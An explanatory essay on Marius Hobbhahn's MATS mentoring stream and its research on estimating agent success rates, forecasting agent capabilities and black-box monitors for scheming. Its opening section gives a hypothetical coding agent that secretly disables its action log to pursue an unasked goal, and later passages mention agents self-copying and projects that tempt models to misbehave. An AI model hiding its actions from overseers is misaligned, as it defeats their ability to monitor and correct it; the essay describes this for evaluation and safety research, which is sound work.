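# Marius Hobbhahn as a MATS mentor and his influence on early-career evaluation researchers

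## From MATS fellow to mentor, and how his stream is run

Marius Hobbhahn is the chief executive and a co-founder of Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In the winter of 2022–23 he was a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs early-career AI safety researchers with mentors, and by the summer of 2024 he had returned as a mentor. The fellows in his group have written on how to measure and forecast what AI systems can do, and how to notice when a system is working against its users. It is harder to judge how much of that work can be attributed to him, which depends partly on how the programme works and what he asks of his fellows.

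An evaluation, or eval, is a systematic measurement of a property of an AI system, such as counting how many of a hundred programming tasks a model completes. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In MATS's *AI Evaluations*, a list of mentors and projects for early 2025, the mentor Francis Rhys Ward suggested testing whether a model can match the performance of a weaker one on a coding test. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do. On the same list, Hobbhahn proposed giving a model an easy opportunity to misbehave, in a situation it takes to be real, and observing whether it does. A model can be able to do something but rarely do it, so one kind of evaluation can't replace the other.

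An agent is a language model with tools and software that let it act over many steps, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and reading the results. Most of Hobbhahn's work concerns scheming, which MATS's *Apollo Research Science of Scheming* defines as "covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals". For example, a coding agent would be scheming if it finished its task and secretly turned off the log of its actions to serve a goal its user never gave it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which came out of joint work with Apollo, uses a slightly narrower definition that requires the model to pretend to be aligned as well as keep a secret.

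### How MATS works

MATS has run since late 2021, and 631 researchers have taken part, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. The initials first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. They now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, according to *MATS Program*, an index on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post informal work. Fellows do research full-time for ten to twelve weeks, most in Berkeley and others in London. MATS pays them $1,250 a week, provides or helps pay for their housing, and gives each of them $2,000 a week for computing. Every fellow belongs to a stream, the group of fellows and projects under one mentor or team of mentors. Midway through, fellows traditionally submit a research plan, and at the end they present their work at a symposium.

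MATS (2026) told prospective applicants in January that about three-quarters of fellows then go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones from the main phase. The extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Because of the extension, a paper that appears a year after a cohort began may well still be MATS work.

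Mentors agree a research question with their fellows or set one themselves, and MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Research managers meet most fellows and mentors weekly, track progress, help when a project stalls, and assist with grant applications and deadlines. A senior research manager says in *About my job* that this lets the mentor and fellows talk about the research while the managers "take care of the other stuff". In the extension, mentors step back and fellows work more independently. MATS's review of the spring 2024 extension found that research managers helped more then than in the main programme.

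So a fellow's success may have several causes. When MATS surveyed its summer 2023 cohort, 61% of fellows said that at least half the value of the programme came from their mentor. The other 39% attributed most of the value to other things, such as peers, managers, money or the office.

Selection also makes a mentor's influence harder to judge. In the round for winter 2027, applicants rank the streams they want, mentors rank the applicants they want, and MATS matches the two lists. Mentors compete for places too. For the winter 2025 cohort, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, and MATS ended up with about 40 mentors and 80 fellows. A well-known mentor will therefore tend to get fellows who would have done well in most streams, so their later record is poor evidence of what he taught them unless something ties it to the teaching.

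### From Tübingen to Apollo

Hobbhahn came to AI safety from academic machine learning. He studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning at Tübingen, where he worked on a doctorate under Philipp Hennig from 2020 to 2023. He researched Bayesian machine learning, which builds models that quantify their own uncertainty, and aimed to make such methods fast enough to use at scale. According to his CV, he was also a part-time research fellow at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, from June 2022 to April 2023.

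Hobbhahn's CV shows an interest in mentoring well before he had his own stream. He founded a scheme that put newcomers to AI safety in touch with senior people, supervised four bachelor's and master's theses, and in 2023 mentored seven students in SPAR, another AI safety research programme.

His own MATS cohort, in the winter of 2022–23, had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, and ran for six weeks online and two months in Berkeley. His mentor was Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and his topic was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because good behaviour serves some other goal. But he published on a different topic, mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. MATS's alumni profile, *Marius Hobbhahn*, mentions several of his forum posts on it, two of which appeared on 1 and 2 February 2023. One of those two dealt with memorisation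 and double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows.

Less than four months later, at the end of May, Hobbhahn and six others, including the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey, announced a new organisation in *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023). Apollo Research (2023) described itself as an evals organisation and divided its agenda between interpretability and tests of behaviour. Its main concern was deception, meaning models that appear aligned but are not. In June, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for start-up costs (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research*, 2023).

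Hobbhahn has since said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He argues that founders "need to know and trust each other", and that it is hard to find people who share your research agenda and whom you also like working with. At MATS, he and his future colleagues could learn what everyone was working on, get to know one another and follow each other's research, all without committing to anything.

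MATS uses this testimonial to advertise the programme, so it deserves some scepticism. Hobbhahn also had other routes into the field, having worked at Epoch and taken part in AI Safety Camp, another research programme, under Beth Barnes's supervision. But his explanation is specific and fits the dates. He thanks MATS for the company of other fellows, and his mentor plays no part in the explanation, though Hubinger may have mattered a great deal to his research. Hobbhahn's own fellows might also credit their peers rather than him, which is relevant to judging his influence on them.

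### What he asks of fellows

Two descriptions of the stream, one for early 2025 and one for summer 2026, show that Hobbhahn tightened its rules in between. In 2025 he offered one to three hours of calls a week, depending on progress, plus Slack messages. By 2026, according to MATS's page for his stream, *Marius Hobbhahn*, the default was two 60-minute calls a week and daily replies on Slack. Two hours is twice the minimum that MATS tells fellows to expect, but everyone in the stream shares that time because they all work on the same project.

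Hubinger, who mentored Hobbhahn, called himself "pretty low-touch" in the early 2025 list and warned applicants that they would have to carry out projects fairly independently. Hobbhahn's style is different, with daily messages, but he still leaves day-to-day decisions to the fellows and hopes that within a few weeks they will understand the project better than he does.

He expects fellows to spend 20% of their time on conceptual work, such as thinking about which techniques to try, and 80% on building things and running experiments. He also prefers that they work on the project full-time, with no other commitments, because he believes they learn most that way. According to the 2026 page, earlier participants called the stream "intense, but in a good way". That quotation was presumably chosen to show the stream in a good light, but it still gives fair warning to applicants who want to keep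 a side project going.

The target has risen as well. In 2025 the goal was a blog post "or other form of publication". In 2026 it was a paper, submitted to a top machine-learning conference before the end of the extension, with blog posts along the way. Hobbhahn says the aim is to make fellows grow as fast as possible. This seems to be more than MATS required of him as a fellow, but it makes good practical sense. In the 2023 survey, three-quarters of fellows told MATS at the end of the programme that their publication record was still an obstacle to a career in alignment. A conference paper is the most direct way to improve that record, which even good forum posts do not do.

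In 2025, his criteria for applicants were some basic research experience, a wish to own and lead a project, and enough skill to write the code. He suggested 1,000 or more hours of Python as a realistic heuristic for coding skill. That is about six months of full-time programming, which would exclude someone who had only taken a course or two, but a self-taught engineer without a doctorate could meet it. In 2026 he gave no number and instead said applicants should enjoy tinkering with language models, be happy to build datasets, and like quick experiments that give direct feedback. MATS now does some of the screening itself. In the winter 2027 round, applicants for empirical research who got far enough had to take a coding assessment of three to five hours.

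### From a choice of projects to a single agenda

The stream worked first on capability estimation, studying in 2024 how to estimate the chance that an agent succeeds at a hard task, though fellows could also work on other subjects. According to MATS's *Sunishchal Dev*, Dev, a fellow that summer, examined the quality of benchmark datasets, particularly safety tests written by language models. Rauno Arike, another fellow that summer, worked with Elizabeth Donoway on evaluations of goal-directedness, according to MATS's *Rauno Arike*. The stream then turned to forecasting, with a paper in February 2025 on predicting what agents would soon be able to do.

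The stream then turned to monitors, systems that watch an agent's behaviour and flag signs of scheming. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues published *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. A black-box monitor has no access to the agent's internal workings. Sinha, Naik and colleagues followed in May 2026 with a second paper on monitors for scheming, for which MATS lists no conference.

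The early 2025 list still let fellows choose among projects that called for rather different skills. They could help design a game in which one team proposes a safety measure and another tries to break it, build scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, or make a realistic demonstration of a model scheming without instructions to do so. On the 2026 page, fellows take on parts of one shared agenda, black-box monitors. Hobbhahn writes there, "I will only focus on this project and no other research."

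Fellows had limited choice even before the list shrank to a single project. All three projects on the 2025 list were Hobbhahn's ideas. Fellows could propose their own, but the bar was "extremely high", and he expected everyone to end up on one of his three.

In exchange, fellows join an established project and don't have to spend the first weeks of a twelve-week programme finding out whether the question is any good. MATS tells applicants that they may also collaborate with members of earlier streams who are still on the project. The author lists support this, since Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper, the two fellows on the ICML paper, are also among the second paper's eight authors. Hobbhahn no longer splits his attention between topics, and the stream can spend its large computing budget on one problem.

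The agenda is also close to what his company needs. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported that the company was building a monitoring team and a product that monitors coding agents. One 2026 version of the stream page lists Hobbhahn as leading Apollo's evals team; another, MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, with the same title and nearly the same text, lists him as leading the monitoring team. He does not give Apollo's needs as the reason for the change, but the overlap can hardly be a coincidence. Fellows get a mentor who thinks about the problem all week, and they learn skills that at least one employer wants. But Apollo now has a commercial interest in the choice of topic, and a fellow who came to doubt the value of monitors would be in an awkward position.

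The loss of ownership is more serious. In 2025 Hobbhahn told applicants that they would spend far more time on the project than he would, and should be comfortable leading it. In 2026 a fellow leads part of a project that others began. Outsiders will find it harder to tell who did what in a paper with eight authors than in one with four, which matters to people trying to establish themselves. Choosing a problem is perhaps the hardest skill in research, and fellows get limited practice at it from one day a week of conceptual work within a fixed agenda. If black-box monitoring turned out to be a dead end, the whole cohort would have spent its time on it.

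The exchange still looks favourable for someone who wants to become good at empirical work quickly. It is a bad one for someone who arrives with their own research question, and Hobbhahn signals this by making interest in this particular project his first criterion. That person has other mentors to consider, since MATS planned for 100 in the summer of 2026. Apollo also has a second MATS stream, Science of Scheming, whose fellows study how scheming arises in models and how it changes with scale.

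## The 2024 project: estimating how often an agent succeeds at a hard task

In the summer of 2024, Axel Højmark, Govind Pimpale and Arjun Panickssery, three fellows in Hobbhahn's stream, tested whether two methods from Google DeepMind correctly estimate how often an AI agent succeeds at a task it usually fails. Hobbhahn and his Apollo colleague Jérémy Scheurer supervised the work. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found that both methods underestimate the success rate, one of them drastically. Højmark and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

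The topic suited the mentors. Earlier that year, Apollo had published a post called *We need a science of evals*, which the paper cites. More broadly, the fellows wanted to predict what future agents could do, and for that they first needed a reliable way to measure low success rates. The stream pursued this goal directly in its 2025 forecasting paper.

### Why counting successes costs too much

The obvious way to measure an agent's success rate is to run the task many times and count the successes, which DeepMind calls the end-to-end method. The resulting estimate is right on average. But if an agent succeeds only once in 10,000 runs, a reliable estimate takes many more than 10,000 runs, which is impractical when each one lasts several hours. The fellows wanted a method that could reliably estimate probabilities as low as one in ten million.

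Developers care about such small chances because some tasks, such as an agent copying itself to new machines, could do serious harm even if the agent rarely succeeds. A low success rate can also rise quickly. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time finishes the whole task in about 1% of runs, but at 90% per step it finishes in 12%. Measuring the low rate accurately would give evaluators some warning before it rises.

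### DeepMind's two methods

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the two methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their tasks included setting up an email account, creating a Bitcoin wallet and implementing a research paper, according to *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the documentation for a public version of the tests. The researchers started with end-to-end runs and used the other methods only when no run succeeded.

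The milestone method splits a task into steps that the agent must complete in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at each step, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it completes that step. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of the agent's success rate on the whole task.

Expert best-of-N is for steps at which the agent fails every time. Each time the agent has to act, the language model generates N continuations (16 in DeepMind's tests), and the evaluator ranks them from most to least probable. A human expert then picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the i-th continuation counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the third as about 3.6.

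To turn bits into a probability, the evaluator multiplies the estimate at each step by 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the rank of the continuation the expert chose. This is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the expert picks the first, the first again and then the third, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 48. The fractions add up to 1 over all possible ranks, so they form a probability distribution over the expert's choices, and information theory converts probabilities into bits in the same way. But the formula doesn't account for how often the agent would have made progress without help, and it fails for that reason.

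### How much the milestone method saves

The fellows gave the example of a task with two steps, each of which the agent completes 1 time in 20, so it completes the whole task 1 time in 400. In 100 end-to-end runs, about 95 fail at the first step and provide no data on the second. There is a 78% chance that all 100 fail, which would give an estimate of zero. With milestones, the evaluator runs each step 100 times. This takes about the same resources, since each step is only part of the task, but it should produce about five successes at each step. Multiplying the two success rates, 5/100 × 5/100, gives 1/400.

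The fellows simulated both procedures ten million times. The milestone estimate had 9.5 times less variance, a measure of how widely estimates scatter around their average, so its typical error was about a third as large.

Their algebra shows why the milestone estimate has a lower variance. Let p be the success rate for the whole task and N the number of runs. The end-to-end estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, which is p²/N times (1/p − 1). The milestone estimate has a variance of roughly p²/N times the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1) over the steps, where pᵢ is the success rate at step i. In the example, these multipliers are 399 for the end-to-end estimate and 19 + 19 = 38 for the milestone estimate, a ratio of about 10.5. Including some small terms that the milestone formula omits lowers the ratio to 9.6, close to the simulated figure.

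Splitting a task this way can't increase the variance. For two steps, (1 + 19)(1 + 19) = 1 + 19 + 19 + 361 = 400. Both estimates include the two 19s in their variance, but only the end-to-end estimate also includes the 361. The same holds for any number of steps, because the extra terms are never negative. Most of the benefit comes from the first few splits, and in the fellows' simulations eight milestones did nearly as well as sixteen. The benefit is also larger for harder tasks, where evaluators need it most.

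### What happened on ten real tasks

The milestone method assumes that the agent can succeed only by completing the chosen steps in the chosen order. To test this assumption, the fellows built ten tasks in which each step used the result of the previous one, a design that should have favoured the method. In one task, the agent worked through a series of folders, solving a puzzle in each to find the next file. Four tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The fellows used OpenAI's GPT-4o on six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 on four. They ran every task 100 times from start to finish and every step 100 times separately, starting each later step from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous step.

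At first they counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under this rule the milestone estimates fitted well, and on nine of the ten tasks the measured success rate fell inside the 97.5% interval around the estimate.

The exception was a task in which the agent edits a program, runs it and edits it again. The agent succeeded in 1% of full runs, but the milestone estimate was 0.1%. Only seven runs had passed the first step, and their poor solutions were a bad starting point for the second. When the fellows started the second step from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The 1% is imprecise because it comes from a single success in 100 runs. Even so, an estimate that changes by a factor of about 40 depending on the starting point is not much use, and this was the only one of the ten tasks with a very low success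 rate.

People care whether the agent gets the job done, whatever route it takes. When the fellows graded only the final answer, the measured success rate was above the milestone method's interval on seven of the ten tasks and within it on the other three. Two of the seven gaps were less than two percentage points and could be chance, but others were far too large for that. The agent solved the puzzle task in 79% of runs, against an estimate of 39%.

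The method misses these successes because it counts only runs that follow the planned route. An agent may do the steps in another order. In DeepMind's task of building a software product, for example, it could install a programming tool before or after signing up for an online service. An agent may also skip a step or guess the result. One of the fellows' tasks had a step with only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier step could still pass that one 1 time in 12. An agent may also find an approach that nobody planned for. On a problem about running speed, the fellows expected the model to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. Sometimes the agent completed a step but did not submit the result, so the grader did not record it.

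In a safety test, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it makes a dangerous agent look safe. The error is also likely to grow. There is no natural order for fixing several bugs in a piece of software, and a request to build a website leaves most of the design open. The fellows expected milestones to become less useful as evaluations grew more complex. They still recommended milestones for a narrow class of tasks with only one plausible route, such as DeepMind's Bitcoin task, in which the agent has to download the software, create a wallet and then generate an address.

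### Why expert best-of-N fails

Expert best-of-N has a more basic fault. It counts at least one bit for every step, even when all the continuations are good and the expert takes the first, so every step at least halves the estimate. If an evaluator adds ten trivial steps to a task, such as printing "hello world" ten times, the agent's real success rate hardly changes, but the estimate falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

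The fellows concluded that no formula could turn the bits into a reliable success rate. Trivial steps could be added to an easy task until it needed as many bits as a hard one, and the two tasks would then have the same score but very different success rates.

One of the ten tasks closely resembles this example. The agent had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result and continue in the same way through eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%. That is almost exactly 1/256, the result of applying the minimum penalty, a halving, at each of the eight steps.

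Højmark and colleagues explained the fault by comparing the method with importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. Importance sampling makes a rare event happen more often, then corrects for this by multiplying by the ratio of the event's real probability to its raised probability. If nearly every continuation makes progress, the expert's help changes little and the correction should be close to 1, but in expert best-of-N it is never more than 1/2. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks, even though the fellows had left failed runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates.

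The bits are misleading when read as a probability, but they may still be useful for comparing two agents on the same task, since the minimum number of bits counted affects both about equally. The documentation describes their purpose similarly, as telling apart agents "close to having a capability versus those far away".

### The fellows' alternative and their advice

The fellows proposed a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many of the sampled continuations would make progress, then continues from the best one. If 3 of 10 would make progress at one step and 5 of 10 at the next, the estimate is 3/10 × 5/10, or 15%. A trivial step where all ten would work leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

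For six of the ten tasks, the results were as follows, with success judged by the final answer alone.

| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone method | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and run a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 25% | 1.7% | 37% |
| Puzzles in folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% | 37% |
| Food sales data | 95% | 77% | 5.5% | 70% |
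| Quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |

The new ratio was clearly more accurate than DeepMind's expert best-of-N, missing the measured success rate by an average of 20 percentage points across all ten tasks, compared with 55. But it did no better than milestones, which missed by 14, and its estimates were too low on eight of the ten tasks. One likely reason is that it assumes a continuation the expert rejects can never lead to success, which the fellows called questionable. Agents sometimes recover from a bad step, and they are getting better at it.

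Højmark and colleagues left the ratio out of the workshop paper. They advised that only plain end-to-end counting was reliable enough for realistic tasks, and that nobody should base critical decisions on the other methods, including their own. They suggested using methods from rare-event statistics, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which follows many partial runs at once and copies the promising ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has since applied that technique to single responses from language models, but not to agents' multi-step tasks, and does not cite the fellows.

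The experiment mostly didn't test the methods on the kind of task they are meant for, where agents almost never succeed. On nine of the ten tasks, the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The fellows said that measuring the true rate on harder tasks would have cost too much, which is the problem they had set out to solve. The argument about trivial steps doesn't depend on the data and holds at any success rate. It is less certain how far the milestone method falls short on very hard tasks, since the evidence comes from a single task and a handful of successes.

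The project was a good choice for a fellowship because it needed only small tasks and inexpensive models, and it tested a leading laboratory's method on a question that matters for safety decisions. The fellows also reported plainly that their own alternative wasn't good enough.

### What ten failures at every step can show

Two years later, in October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examined one of DeepMind's milestone results in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* to work out what conclusions such results can support. The task was to implement a research paper, and it had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed every milestone in all ten unguided runs. Phuong and colleagues had reported that the chance of success was below 1 in 2,700.

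The figure of 1 in 2,700 is a Bayesian upper bound. DeepMind's researchers started by assuming that every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely at each milestone, then updated on the ten failures. After the update, there was a 97.5% probability that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700. That probability depends on the starting assumptions, so it does not guarantee that the procedure will be wrong at most 2.5% of the time whatever the true success rates are.

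The bound also covers only a single trial, and an agent in use may try repeatedly. How fast the risk then grows depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, the agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts by a simple formula and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is only 10. They calculated these limits directly from the forty failures, not from the figure of 1 in 2,700.

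The difference is so large because an agent that starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. Suppose the agent has an 8.8% chance at each milestone. Forty failures in forty attempts would still happen 1 time in 40, so the record can't rule out that rate at 97.5% confidence. Within 100 attempts, the agent would finish about 0.5% of the time if it started over after each failure and about 98% of the time if it kept its progress. Many real tasks are closer to the case where progress is kept, since software stays installed and files stay saved when a later step goes wrong.

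Even the limit of 10 attempts assumes, without testing it, that the agent does no better from states it reaches by itself than from states the evaluators prepared, and that it has no other route to the goal. The second assumption raises the problem the fellows found, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite the fellows' evidence that milestone estimates can be too low as a reason for caution.

They also require that the success rate at each milestone stay under the measured limit regardless of what happened earlier, which fails if successes share a cause. For example, an agent might refuse to help in nine deployments out of ten and do everything asked in the tenth. Testing each milestone in fresh deployments would give a success rate of 1 in 10, and multiplying four of these rates would give 1 in 10,000, but the agent would complete the whole task in 1 deployment out of 10.

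## The 2025 papers: forecasting agent abilities and measuring goal drift

Two of the three fellows who worked on the 2024 study of how often agents succeed at hard tasks then tried to predict what agents would be able to do a year ahead. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, with five forecasts for January 2026 across three benchmarks. Four forecasts were lower than the scores models actually reached, and one was higher.

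Jérémy Scheurer of Apollo had the original idea and drew up the first plan. The two fellows ran all the experiments, and Højmark suggested the ability score that the final forecasts rely on. Hobbhahn supervised the project with Scheurer and wrote the paper with Pimpale. The subject was close to Hobbhahn's earlier work, and the paper cites a 2022 study he co-wrote on how fast the computing power used to train AI models was growing.

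### From a release date to a benchmark score

The simplest forecast fits an S-shaped curve directly to past scores. If x is a model's release date and y is its score on a benchmark, from 0 to 1, the curve is

y = σ(ax + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ rises slowly from 0, then steeply, then flattens just below 1, which suits a test where scores cannot exceed 100%. The forecaster chooses a and b so that the curve passes as close as possible to the known scores. Pimpale and colleagues fitted it only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten, because they wanted to predict the performance of the best available model rather than the average one. They called this a one-step forecast.

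A two-step forecast goes through a general ability score, z. A straight line predicts ability from the release date, and an S-curve then predicts the benchmark result from ability:

z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f).

Substituting the line into the curve gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is again an S-curve in the release date. Both kinds of forecast therefore have the same shape, but the two-step forecast can use more data. Few models are ever at the frontier, but the fellows could fit the second curve to every model with a known ability and score, since they expected weak and strong models to follow the same relationship.

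They tried two ability scores. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns wins and losses into a number, and a 400-point lead corresponds to 10-to-1 odds of winning. A rating is only meaningful relative to those of the other models in the pool.

The other was the first principal component of benchmark results. In a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, this is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. It captured about 80% of the variation in earlier research that the fellows built on, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But it stops being informative once models reach the top of all the benchmarks in the table.

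### Choosing a method

The fellows also tried forecasting from the amount of computing used in training instead of the release date. They could use each starting point with either of the two ability scores or with neither, so they had six methods to compare.

They tested these on 38 openly available models and six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table shows the root-mean-square error for frontier models, where 0.08 means a typical miss of about eight percentage points.

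| Ability score in between | Starting from training computing | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The principal component did best, but the fellows used Elo for their real forecasts because almost all of the leading developers' models had an Elo rating. Many of those models lacked results on some of the benchmarks needed to calculate the principal component, and the developers no longer published how much compute they used for training.

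This was a reasonable choice, since the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is based on a handful of frontier models and could easily be noise. The bigger weakness is that some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is little evidence of how well the method forecasts a year ahead. It also included no agent tasks.

Elo ratings do not fully capture how well a model performs as an agent. In the fellows' own data, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly equal ratings, 1285 and 1284. In the same simple set-up, however, Claude solved 33% of a set of programming tasks and GPT-4o solved 21%.

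A straight line from release date to ability accounted for more than 91% of the variation in either ability score, partly because the definition of the frontier excludes any model that scored below an earlier one. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a much weaker relationship, with release date accounting for about half the variation in its main ability factor. Forecasters still use the general approach. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, estimates each model's ability from its results and uses the trend to forecast how long a task the best models can complete, measured in human working time.

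### The forecasts for January 2026

The forecasts covered three benchmarks for agents. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent must fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that 0 is the starting solution and 1 is the level of a human expert.

An agent's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing to bring out a model's best performance. The fellows gave 17 models a plain set-up with two command-line tools and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and two million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this set-up and 62% with the best public one.

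They therefore made two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from the plain set-up, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, they used scores from METR, the independent evaluator that created it. METR had not put much effort into elicitation, so there was no high-elicitation forecast.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives scores for all three benchmarks at the end of 2025.

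| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Score at end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | High forecast 6 points too high |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | High forecast 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 | Low forecast up to 0.40 too low |

Developers work hard to get their best scores, so the 80.9% is not a fair test of the low forecast for SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is a closer comparison because it gives every model the same minimal set-up with a single command-line tool. Of the models available in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 76.4%, and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8%, so the low forecast of 54% was about 22 points too low.

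The RE-Bench result also calls for some caution. The 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind later scored at 1.04. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind's testers left out two of the seven tasks, gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the others, and counted the best attempt on all but one. Differences in scoring might explain about 0.1 points, since Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.61 and the fellows' data had it at 0.51. Even so, the forecast was clearly too low.

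Human forecasters did somewhat better. Epoch AI's figures come from a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were 88% for SWE-bench Verified, 62% for Cybench and 1.1 for RE-Bench. The fellows' high forecasts were about as accurate for the first two benchmarks but far less accurate for RE-Bench. Some respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which came too late to be included in the fellows' data.

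Pimpale and colleagues also expected that, with high elicitation, agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026, according to *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on LessWrong. The predicted date was nearly right, but scores did not rise smoothly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) shows that the leading models were all within a point of 80% in February, and Mythos Preview then scored 13 points higher.

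On Cybench, the fellows expected a score of 90% around December 2026 and put only a 2.5% chance on reaching it before April. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved every task Anthropic gave it, according to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, so the score on the full set could be as low as 87.5%, but it was probably above 90%, which would put the result outside the fellows' interval.

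For RE-Bench, they expected agents to match the human expert level around December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November 2025, about 13 months early. That date was inside the 95% interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so it ruled out very little.

### Did they underestimate computing at run time?

The fellows had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through more or better training. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models with o1 in late 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more computing power at run time.

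The warning was justified. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one ability score. Four of the fellows' five forecasts turned out to be too low.

The pattern of errors also fits. On SWE-bench Verified, the fellows predicted a 33-point gap between high and low elicitation, but the actual gap was less than five points. Reasoning models can plan, check their work and try again in a simple set-up, while earlier models did so mainly in elaborate ones. The best public set-ups of 2024 used extra computation at run time, so the high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified allowed for some of this effect. As the fellows noted, people had put far less effort into elicitation on Cybench, and even the high-elicitation forecast for that benchmark was far too low.

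Run-time computing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training and test set-ups also improved over the same period. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded its set-up, including the token limits. Some of the 22-point error may therefore come from the fellows' limits on each run. A clean test would run the newer models in the fellows' original set-up.

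Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the one forecast that was too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 of the 500 problems, ones that o3 often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. An agent that failed all of the roughly 82 faulty problems could score at most 84%, but the fellows' S-curve assumed that 100% was attainable. Epoch AI puts the share of faulty problems at only 5–10% and doubts that they held scores down to 80%. AI Futures Project also predicted too high a score. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a forecast of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

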